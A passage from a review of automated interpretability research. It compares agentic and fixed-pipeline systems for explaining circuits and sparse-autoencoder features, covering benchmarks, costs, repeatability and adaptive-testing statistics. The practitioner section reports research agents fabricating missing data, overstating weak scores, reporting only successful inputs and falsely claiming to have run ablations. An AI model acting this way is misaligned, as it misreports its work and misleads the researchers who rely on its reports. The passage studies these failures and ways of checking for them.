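A cleaner test would use circuits with no published explanations that the agent's language model could have memorized. Khan and colleagues excluded IOI for this reason and tested their agent on purpose-built circuits instead.

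### Published roles that may be wrong

The experts' answers are not always reliable either. Haklay and colleagues took their Pythia-160M circuit from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which lists head 2.6 as a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. The researchers then checked 150 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

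In all but very short texts, a head that attended to earlier tokens at random would fall far below 42%, so this head does seem to favour the previous token. The label describes what the head contributes to one task, and ordinary text is a different test from the IOI prompts used for that task. The result shows that the label is incomplete as a general description, but it doesn't prove that the head has a different role in the circuit.

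Part of the difficulty is deciding how often a head must show a behaviour to earn a label. For several other types of head, Tigges and colleagues required a score of only 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour, along with evidence that the head affected the task. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they wanted to apply the same criteria throughout training, so consistency mattered more than the exact cut-off. They also found that heads in Pythia-160M can lose a role during training while others take it over, so a label may hold for only one version of a model.

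Entity tracking has a larger problem of this kind. Its biggest published group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the correct object and promote it as the next word. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object more than half the time. Head 14.13 did so in 2% of cases. For head 24.5, the logit lens gave the highest probability to a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

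Patching gave less reason to doubt the labels. Haklay and colleagues counted how often replacing a head's output raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been suppressing that object. This happened in at most 18% of cases for each of the 40 heads, so most of them don't seem to suppress the correct object, even if many don't clearly fetch it.

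These labels affect the comparison because value fetchers make up most of the entity-tracking circuit. If a system accurately reported that head 14.13 rarely attends to the correct object, the judge might match that description to another role and mark it wrong. An agent could therefore score lower because it investigated such heads more carefully.

### Swapping heads to check a grouping

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same after one head's weights replace the other's. The researchers separately swap the key and query weights (KQ), which determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV), which determine what information it passes on.

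After each swap, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $A = (P + Q)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, A),$$

which is zero if the two sets are identical. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average effect of the two swaps:

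$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right).$$

The researchers measured these distances on 40 prompts per task and used them to give each grouping a silhouette score. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

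$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.67, which would suggest that it belongs in the other group. The grouping's score is the average over all its heads.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best | Single pass, average | Single pass, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
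| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Greater-Than is missing, probably because all its attention heads belong to one published group and a silhouette needs at least two.

On average, both systems did clearly better than random groupings and mostly worse than the experts. The agent was ahead of the single pass on the two IOI circuits and behind on the other three, so the two systems also tied on this measure, which doesn't use published answers. On most tasks, the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. The main exception was entity tracking, where the single pass had a small but fairly consistent lead.

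The best groupings from at least one system beat the experts' on three tasks. However, each system had fifteen attempts per task and the experts had only one grouping, so luck probably explains some of this. Researchers can still use the measure to choose among repeated runs, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but they should check the chosen grouping on new prompts.

The swap scores also partly agreed with the published groupings. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to have higher component assignment accuracy. The rank correlation was strongest for IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.74, and close to zero for IOI in Pythia-160M.

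Even the experts' scores were far below the maximum of 1, and on coloured objects they were barely above zero. Either the published groups contain heads with different functions, or swapping fails to detect some of what those heads have in common. Two heads in different layers could perform the same function but need their input in different forms, so swapping their weights would disrupt both. Conversely, two heads with little influence on the output would seem interchangeable even if their functions differed.

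The measure covers only attention heads and scores how a system groups them, not how it describes them. A system could put all the name movers in one group, mislabel them as previous-token heads, and still get a perfect score.

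## Does a prescribed order of stages help an agent or hold it back?

Haklay and colleagues' agent could choose its own experiments but did no better than a single pass. Khan and colleagues also built an agent to explain circuit components, but gave it less freedom. Their system, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), takes the backbone model through the same stages for every component. They compared it with a general coding agent that had the same problem but no set stages.

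### Circuits with known roles

Khan and colleagues built their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from circuits whose components do known jobs. The circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out short programs, with a map from each program step to the component that performs it. AgenticInterpBench has 84 of these circuits with 163 labelled components in total, so a typical circuit has only two.

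One program reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The first layer's MLP detects whether each letter is "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages that signal over the letters so far.

The system has to give each component one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
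|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token | MLP layer | 15 |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

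The system can guess the correct tag more often than one time in five because the component's type (MLP layer or head) is available to it. Labeling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would be correct for 104 of the 163 components (64%).

The system also writes a sentence about each component's role. Two language models rate each sentence as correct, partly correct or wrong, and the lower rating counts. Finally, the system describes what the whole circuit computes, and this description is used to measure task accuracy.

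### What HyVE fixes

For each component, HyVE runs these steps:

1. Observe. The backbone plans which activity to record, then writes and runs the code. It may not intervene on the model yet.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it passes on.
3. Plan a causal test, such as activation patching, and state what the hypothesis predicts.
4. Write and run the code for the test. After an error, the backbone can read the message and try again, up to a limit.
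5. Decide whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. The prompt tells the backbone to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
6. After a refutation, go back to step 2. After three failed hypotheses, keep the latest as a tentative explanation and move on.

When it has worked through all the components, the backbone assigns the tags and describes the task.

HyVE fixes the order of stages and the budget, but its backbone generates the content of every plan. It therefore selects inputs and tools as an open agent would, but follows a fixed-stage loop in how it responds to a failed test and when it stops. If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE always proposes another one without a new round of observation. It stops working on a component once a hypothesis is supported, however narrow the test was.

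### The running fraction

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HyVE explained the "x" detector in one round. Claude recorded the MLP layer's output for each letter. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the outputs for "a", "b" and "c" differed from one another by at most 0.07. Claude proposed that the layer detects "x" and tested this with two swaps, giving an "x" the output for another letter and giving another letter the output for "x". The swaps had 97% and 99% of the full effect.

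The attention head went less well. Claude correctly proposed that it computes the running fraction, but added that it attends more to "x" than to other letters. Suppose the head gives each "x" a weight of $w$ and every other letter a weight of 1, and averages a signal that is 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise. With $n$ copies of "x" among $t$ letters, its output is

$$\frac{wn}{wn + (t - n)} .$$

If $w = 1$, this is $n/t$, the right answer. If $w = 3$, the output at the end of "c, x, a" is 3/5 instead of 1/3. The head works as intended only if it weights all letters equally, as the trained head does.

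Claude planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. This test can show that the head is needed for the task, but its result would be much the same whether the attention weights were equal or unequal. HyVE required a causal test and Claude planned one, but the final description still included the wrong part of the hypothesis and was rated partly correct. Inspecting the attention weights would have revealed the error.

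### Taking a stage away

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four backbones, then removed either the observation stage or the validation loop.

| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Task accuracy, no observation | Task accuracy, no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
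| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Task accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by between 1 and 18 percentage points. The tag and description scores also fell in 14 of 16 cases. Qwen's tag accuracy is only three points above the guessing rule's, although it compares well with Qwen's other scores.

Each of the 84 circuits accounts for 1.2 points, so Qwen's losses amount to one or two circuits and GPT-5.4's to about three. Losses that small could be due to chance. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE three times on a subset of 31 circuits, the standard deviation of task accuracy was 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude. The evidence for the two stages comes mainly from Claude and Gemini, which lost between 10 and 18 points.

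Those losses are good evidence that an agent should observe a component and test its hypotheses about it, but they don't show that the order matters. Removing the validation loop leaves the backbone with no causal evidence, and removing the observation stage makes it propose a hypothesis before it has measured anything. An agent free to observe and test in any order might do equally well, but the ablations don't test this.

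### Good plans and broken code

Khan and colleagues rated the intermediate steps for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2 to see which stage went wrong. With the three commercial backbones, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the backbone had observed, compared with only 7 for Qwen. Qwen tended to start from a reasonable observation and add unsupported details, such as specific functions for single neurons.

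The tests were a different matter:

| Backbone | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Share of code calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code calls failed, and it left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two commercial models did. Claude's tests were less sound, but its code nearly always ran, and it had the highest tag accuracy. The soundness ratings are the least certain numbers here because the two human raters agreed only moderately on what makes a plan sound.

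Many of the backbones' errors were mundane, such as mixing up array shapes, miscounting positions because of the extra token at the start of each sequence, or not storing output under the required name. Khan and colleagues think that simpler helper functions could prevent some of these errors without changing the loop. If so, part of GPT-5.4's low score is due to HyVE's tools rather than to the fixed order of stages.

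### The same model without the stages

The most direct comparison tested HyVE against Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 31 circuits with 55 components, Claude Code received the same context as HyVE except for the workflow.

HyVE and Claude Code both had a task accuracy of 0.767. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, and 94% of its code calls ran, compared with 69% of Claude Code's. The two differed more in how they reached their answers. Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

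Those four cases show how little understanding of the circuit the task score requires. Each system receives up to five examples of the circuit's input and output. One program turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. It might be tripling each number or multiplying it by the length of the list, and a second list of a different length would show which, without any study of the network. HyVE's final prompt instructs the backbone to favor the examples over the mechanisms if the two conflict. A tie on task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the two systems understood the circuits equally well, and the component scores, where HyVE was ahead, matter more.

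Claude Code's 0.767 is still well above the 0.57 that HyVE scored with the same backbone and no observation stage. The two figures come from different sets of circuits, so the gap is only suggestive, but a fixed order that lacks a necessary stage may well be worse than no fixed order. A possible reason for the gap is that HyVE's last stage builds on whatever the earlier stages produced, including guesses made without measurements, while Claude Code can examine anything before it answers.

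HyVE's lead on components may come from its workflow's instruction to test every hypothesis causally, rather than from the order of its stages. Khan and colleagues removed the workflow as a whole, so Claude Code probably lost that instruction along with the order. A third system could separate the two by giving Claude Code only one rule, that every claim about a component needs an intervention. If this system performed as well as HyVE on components, the rule would explain HyVE's lead.

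HyVE also works through the components one at a time, with separate attempts for each, whereas Claude Code could divide its effort freely among them. The comparison covers only one backbone and one coding agent. The result could easily be different with GPT-5.4, which produces better plans but worse code.

### Addition in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's circuits are very small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. An earlier study had found a small part of the model that is enough to complete prompts such as "12+30+7=". Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand, deliberately keeping four that look important but aren't needed.

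The last MLP layer is one of these. Under the logit lens, the right answer is among its top five tokens in 57% of prompts. But the same output supports the three numbers being added and their pairwise sums nearly as strongly, and removing the layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Three people rated each backbone's descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
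|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best task accuracy on the small circuits but was by far the worst here. It often treated a strong logit-lens signal, or attention to a suggestive position, as proof that a component caused the answer. HyVE's validation stage is meant to prevent this mistake, and Gemini went through it like the other backbones. The loop can make a backbone run an intervention, but the backbone still plans it and judges the result.

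Claude's work on one attention head shows the loop at its best. The head attends mostly to the third number. Claude proposed that the head is the main route by which this number reaches the end of the prompt, and then removed it. Accuracy didn't drop, so HyVE's rules required Claude to record a refutation and propose another hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, active when two other heads are removed. Khan and colleagues' own measurements broadly agree, although they show that the head already matters when only one of those two is removed. Removing the first lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, and stopping the backup head from reading the third number then lowers it to about 52%. With both removed, accuracy is 41%, and removing the backup head as well lowers it to 12%.

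The rule about refuted hypotheses required the agent to take a second look. An agent without set stages could have done the same, or it could have concluded from the first result that the head does nothing and moved on to the next one.

### What practitioners report

Researchers who use agents every day have mixed feelings about routines. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with an agent called Scribe at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The company's researchers argue that the most ambitious questions can't be reduced to a checklist, or even given a stopping condition in advance, because the agent has to follow surprising leads and drop unproductive ones.

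In one open-ended test, they gave Scribe a model of DNA called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. The features it returned included one for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. The Evo 2 paper had already described that feature, but Scribe hadn't been told to look for it, and no stage of a pipeline would have named it as the target.

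The same researchers found that agents left to themselves tend to favour positive results. When a bug blocks its work, an agent might invent the missing data and plot the trend it expected. It might also describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", report only the one input in a hundred that worked, or accept a perfect score that came from an error in its own code. Experiments lack the pass-or-fail tests that software has, so the agent can't easily tell whether it has finished or whether the result is right.

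Goodfire's remedy is a second model that critiques the experiment, either while it runs or afterward. In one session, GPT-5 spotted a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code. This adds a fixed check, much as SAIA does for vision models, but still lets the agent choose the order of its work. Goodfire's researchers also run several agents on the same question, since different approaches may each find something and agreement between them counts as replication.

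A change to the tools helped most. Scribe works in a live notebook, where a loaded model stays in memory and the agent can fix and rerun a single failed step. HyVE starts a fresh process for every piece of code, so the agent has to rebuild its variables each time. That may have contributed to HyVE's execution errors, though GPT-5.4 and Claude had very different failure rates under the same conditions.

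All this comes from experience with 2025 models, and Goodfire ran no controlled comparison. Its researchers were also considering a more open-ended task, such as finding something interesting in a genome. HyVE's backbone is given a specific component and must explain what it does, a task far better suited to a fixed routine.

A critic should probably read the code as well as the report. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. Requiring a validation stage does not protect against this if the only evidence that the stage was carried out is the agent's own summary.

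### Newer agents with no set order

SAGE and InterpAgent (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) also prescribe their stages, but neither study ran the same underlying model without them. The more recent *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what current models do with complete freedom. It gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked each to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test texts, could search for active features or measure chosen ones, and decided when to stop.

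Many of the agents' tests were good. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature about cats, it found a candidate with an activation of 33 on sentences about real cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so Claude rejected it and chose a better one.

When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote one sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English and measured a candidate on all three. It submitted the feature even though the activation was higher for English (4.5) than for Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with a feature for clinical symptoms, dismissing a strong response to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. Both agents had already designed and run the right experiment, so an extra stage requiring one would not have prevented these mistakes.

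Tan and colleagues also recorded how often each agent went back to searching after starting to test candidates, which a strict sequence would forbid. Kimi K3, which had the best overall score, did so in 17% of its investigations. Claude Opus 5, less than half a point behind, did so in 62%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which placed sixth, did so in 88%. Across all ten agents, the rank correlation between going back and overall score was about −0.05. Ten agents are too few to rule out a modest effect, and agents may go back mostly when a search is going badly. Still, these results give no evidence that the freedom to return to an earlier stage separates good investigators from poor ones.

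The best agent scored 66 overall, against 86 for features that experts had selected. Much of the shortfall was in steering, which measures how far turning a feature up pushes the model's output towards the concept. The top agent scored 31 on steering, against 58 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues treat this as a weakness in causal validation, but the agents' only tool measured activations. They couldn't turn a feature up before submitting it, so they couldn't have checked its steering effect whether they worked freely or in a fixed order.

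### Routines outside interpretability

Machine learning engineering has better-controlled comparisons. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varies the harness (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work) while keeping the budget and underlying model the same. Access to a coding-agent environment made the biggest difference. Nothing added beyond that, such as a prescribed search procedure or a team of agents, gave a statistically significant gain. Weaker models still benefited from human-designed workflows, but the benefit disappeared as the models improved.

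HyVE's ablations don't follow that pattern. Qwen, the weakest backbone, lost the least performance when Khan and colleagues removed a stage. It may have been too weak to use the stages, since most of its hypotheses went beyond its observations and its test plans seldom tested those hypotheses. The routine seems to have helped models that could carry out each step well but might not have done so without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also behaved this way in Claude Code.

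Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic provide a stronger case for letting agents choose their own steps. Their agents, which had no set workflow, worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as training on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five further days. Blockchain News reports that performance fell sharply when Anthropic imposed more structure in earlier trials, and that agents left alone ran less resource-intensive tests first, but it gives no figures for either.

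Those agents could learn how well each idea had worked by submitting predictions to a scoring server. With that feedback, a skipped experiment or a misread result soon shows up as a lack of progress. Claude Code had no such feedback when it explained a circuit from its examples alone, and its answer looked finished whether or not it had loaded the model.

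## What does each design give up in cost, coverage and repeatability?

### Checking a label costs more than writing it

A fixed pipeline spends far less on writing labels than on scoring them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their pipeline could explain a million features for $200. That looks too low. Each explanation draws on 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, and at the token price behind their scoring estimates, those 1,280 tokens alone would cost about $440 per million features. Scoring is much more expensive either way. These are their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

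| Scorer | Tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,200 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,800 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one call per passage | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 543,600 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50. The cheaper kind of simulation requires the scoring model's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide them. Getting simulation scores from those models means requesting one token at a time, which costs roughly 30 times as much as fuzzing.

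### What a whole autoencoder costs

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared single-pass explanation with InterpAgent's revision loop on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini. A single-pass explanation took one call, 727 tokens and 7 seconds. The loop took 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and almost three minutes, and cost 34 times as much. That was still only $0.006 per feature, because GPT-4o mini is cheap. They project less than $0.13 per feature for GPT-5.4, but the projection is unreliable because the same method puts GPT-4o mini at only a third of its measured cost.

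SAGE uses far more. Han and colleagues report 26,500 tokens per turn with ten starting hypotheses. If each feature took ten turns, an autoencoder with 16,000 features would need

$$26{,}500 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \approx 4.2 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The assumed ten turns is too low. When Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on 100 features, it used an average of 796,000 tokens per feature, equivalent to about 30 turns. At that rate, 16,000 features would take 12.7 billion tokens.

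Khan and colleagues give both token counts and costs for HyVE, which imply an average price of about $2.50 to $4 per million tokens, input and output combined, for the three commercial backbones. The next table applies that range to several jobs. Its first row uses token counts from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), where GPT-5.2 uses about 4,000 input tokens and about 200 output tokens for each explanation.

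| Job | Tokens per feature | Tokens for 16,000 features | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass explanation | 4,200 | 67 million | $170–270 |
| InterpAgent | 16,900 | 270 million | $700–1,100 |
| Fuzzing score | 19,800 | 320 million | $800–1,300 |
| Simulation score, token by token | 543,600 | 8.7 billion | $22,000–35,000 |
| DAFI | 758,000 | 12.1 billion | $30,000–49,000 |
| SAGE | 796,000 | 12.7 billion | $32,000–51,000 |
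| Claude Code, no budget limit | 13.3 million | 213 billion | $530,000–850,000 |

Cost doesn't depend on the design alone. InterpAgent's whole loop uses fewer tokens than computing one fuzzing score, and a fixed pipeline with token-by-token simulation costs about two thirds as much as SAGE. DAFI's total cost also includes its tests of each feature's effect on the output, which SAGE doesn't run.

The last row shows the tradeoffs of giving an agent nearly complete freedom. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same targets as DAFI and let it decide what to change after each round. On 25 features, its input score was 94.0%, compared with DAFI's 91.4% on 100 features, but its output score was lower, at 54.8% against 66.7%. In a second test, they limited Claude Code's usage based on DAFI's, but the limit applied only when Claude Code began a new round. It still used about four times as many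 tokens as DAFI, and its input score fell to 84.0%.

These conversions may overstate what agents cost. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) puts the discount at about a factor of ten and reports that this repeated text makes up most of an agent's raw token count. If it made up 80% of SAGE's tokens, SAGE would cost roughly half as much.

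Explaining circuit components costs little in total because there are few of them. HyVE cost $0.91 per component with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $0.48 with GPT-5.4 and $0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so explaining all of them with Claude would cost about $140 at that rate. Components of a naturally trained model may take more work to explain than those in HyVE's benchmark.

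### One scan for every feature

Collecting evidence also takes computing time, and here the fixed pipeline has an advantage that grows with the number of features. Neuronpedia runs 4.7 million tokens of text through Gemma-2-2B, and this single pass supplies exemplars for every feature in all the layers under study. Instead of using corpus exemplars, DAFI starts by scanning the vocabulary, which takes only 0.5 million tokens and also provides evidence for all features. However, any follow-up scan provides evidence only for the feature that prompted it.

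For a single feature, DAFI's method needs about an eighth as much text as the corpus pass. Follow-up scans add an average of 83,000 tokens per feature, so the advantage disappears at around 50 features. At 100 features, DAFI had processed 86% more text than the corpus pass. Just five of the 100 features accounted for all 29 follow-up scans.

In one of those five, the extra scans found activations that the first scan missed. The first scan tried 255,994 tokens on their own, and none activated the feature. The agent then put the word "Despite" in front of a random sample of tokens and got four weak responses, so it repeated the full scan with "Despite" before each token. This time 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to activate on a concession followed by something good. A pipeline limited to the first template would have recorded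 that the feature never activates.

### Full coverage and its gaps

Even a pipeline that processes every feature can leave gaps in coverage. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. The explainer has no exemplars for features that never activated and may have few for those that rarely did. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the two figures fell to 1% and 15%.

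The pipeline also shows the explainer only 32 tokens at a time. If a feature responds to the second mention of a person's name, the first mention may lie outside the excerpt, and the explainer would probably describe the feature as responding to names. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such long-range patterns. This problem affects every feature of this kind, but a designer who discovers it can lengthen the excerpts and rerun the pipeline on the whole set of features.

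Agents have covered far fewer model components than the 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's release. SAGE was tested on only 120 features, which Han and colleagues attribute to limited resources, and InterpAgent's largest test covered 1,600.

Researchers can lower the cost of explanation by explaining fewer features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* first ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's answer and keeps at most 100 per prompt. An average prompt activates 4,188 features in a Llama model, so keeping 100 cuts the number of explanations by a factor of about 42. If the ranking wrongly drops a feature, that feature gets no label.

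Agents' results are also harder to compare. A pipeline gives every feature the same kind of test, so a researcher can sort 16,000 scores and start with the lowest. InterpAgent's scores can't be ranked this way because each hypothesis gets its own test prompts. Free-text descriptions, such as those from Haklay and colleagues' agent, need a judge before anyone can count them. HyVE's five tags are easy to count but lose detail. For instance, the tag "aggregator" doesn't show whether a head weights all letters equally.

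### Does a second run give the same answer?

ACDC returns the same graph if the prompts, metric, threshold and order of tests don't change, except in rare cases when a rounding difference moves a connection across the threshold. Different prompts can produce a different graph.

Feature labels have a problem that begins before any explainer runs, because training the autoencoder again yields a different set of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed:

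| Number of features | Share with a match in the other run |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

Almost half the labels for the largest autoencoder would therefore describe features that the second run didn't reproduce. Barez and colleagues note that common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.

Stability can also serve as a filter. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Having a language model judge all 2,048 features would cost about $420, but judging only those that recur across independently trained autoencoders would cost $43. The filter loses some good features; in a trial on 141 features, the costs per find imply about 17 finds without it and 9 with it. It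 also requires training the extra autoencoders.

Single-pass labels depend on the model that writes them: Han and colleagues observe that different language models often explain the same feature differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the pipeline, and it tests two possible causes separately, the explaining model and the wording. In one experiment, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explain features from the same ten exemplars, and a single scorer rates both sets of explanations. In another, a model paraphrases each explanation three times, and the scorer rates all four versions on the same text. Any difference between those four scores comes from the wording or the scorer.

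Averages over many features are much steadier. He and colleagues repeated their experiment with SAEExplainer under four random seeds, and its generative accuracy ranged only from 39.8% to 41.9%. The explanation of a given feature may still change between runs, since gains on some features can offset losses on others.

In Khan and colleagues' repeated runs of the HyVE agent, task accuracy varied much less with Gemini (standard deviation of 1 percentage point) and Qwen (less than half a point) than with Claude and GPT-5.4. Qwen was the only model sampled at a nonzero temperature; the others ran at temperature zero. Qwen solved about nine of the 31 circuits per run, but the totals don't show whether it solved the same ones each time.

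Haklay and colleagues' results offer only weak evidence that an agent, which can run different experiments each time, varies more than a single pass. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of their head-swapping score averaged 0.09 for the agent and 0.08 for the single pass. The agent varied more on three tasks, less on one, and the same amount on the fifth. Some of the variation came from the final grouping step, which both systems shared and which the researchers repeated five times for each set of descriptions. That step could hide a larger difference between the descriptions themselves.

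### The price of choosing tests as you go

An agent that picks each test after seeing earlier results can also mistake noise for a pattern. Suppose it tries 20 explanations of a feature, all of them useless, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

If the agent reports only the explanation that passed, it looks like a finding at the usual 5% level.

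When someone lists the 20 explanations in advance, each has to pass a stricter test, which it has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes by luck then falls back to about 5%. An agent has no such list, because it chooses its fifth explanation based on the results of the first four. Different results would have led to a different fifth explanation, so the number of explanations it tried understates the number it could have tried.

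Reusing the same test data makes this worse, because each answer reveals some of that data's quirks. For questions fixed in advance, the amount of data needed for reliable answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. For questions that depend on earlier answers, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method whose data requirement grows with the square root of the number of questions, and cites a proof that no efficient method can do much better in general. With this method, asking 100 times as many questions takes about ten times as much data.

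The usual protection is a holdout, data that the analyst sets aside to check the final result. A holdout works only once, because an analyst who revises the hypothesis after a failed check and tries again begins to fit the holdout too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues demonstrate this on synthetic data and propose a holdout that stays valid when reused.

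With this method, the analyst explores the training data freely but can query the holdout only through a program. In one version, the program compares a result on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

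Interpretability researchers seldom need such an elaborate method, because they can run the subject model on new text. A final fuzzing test on 100 new passages uses about 20,000 tokens, or 2.5% of the tokens SAGE uses per feature. But the agent must settle on its explanation before the test. If it revises the explanation after a poor result, the next test must use a new set of passages.

A fixed pipeline has the same problem if it writes many explanations and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose a scorer has to sort 20 passages, half of which activate the feature, and a useless explanation leaves it guessing. The chance of getting at least 15 right is about 2%. If the pipeline writes 25 useless explanations and their scores are independent, the chance that the best one does this well is

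$$1 - (1 - 0.0207)^{25} \approx 0.41 .$$

Among 1,000 features for which the explainer found nothing useful, about 410 would get a label that scored 75% or more. Retesting each of those labels once on 20 new passages would cut that number to about eight or nine. Using 100 passages from the start would also screen out useless labels, since guessing almost never gets 75 of them right. The pipeline's one advantage over an agent is that its designers know the number of attempts in advance and can allow for it.

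New passages don't help if the agent chooses the wrong analysis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset but applied a linear regression anyway, which led to a false discovery. The code was technically valid, so checking it for errors would not have caught the mistake.

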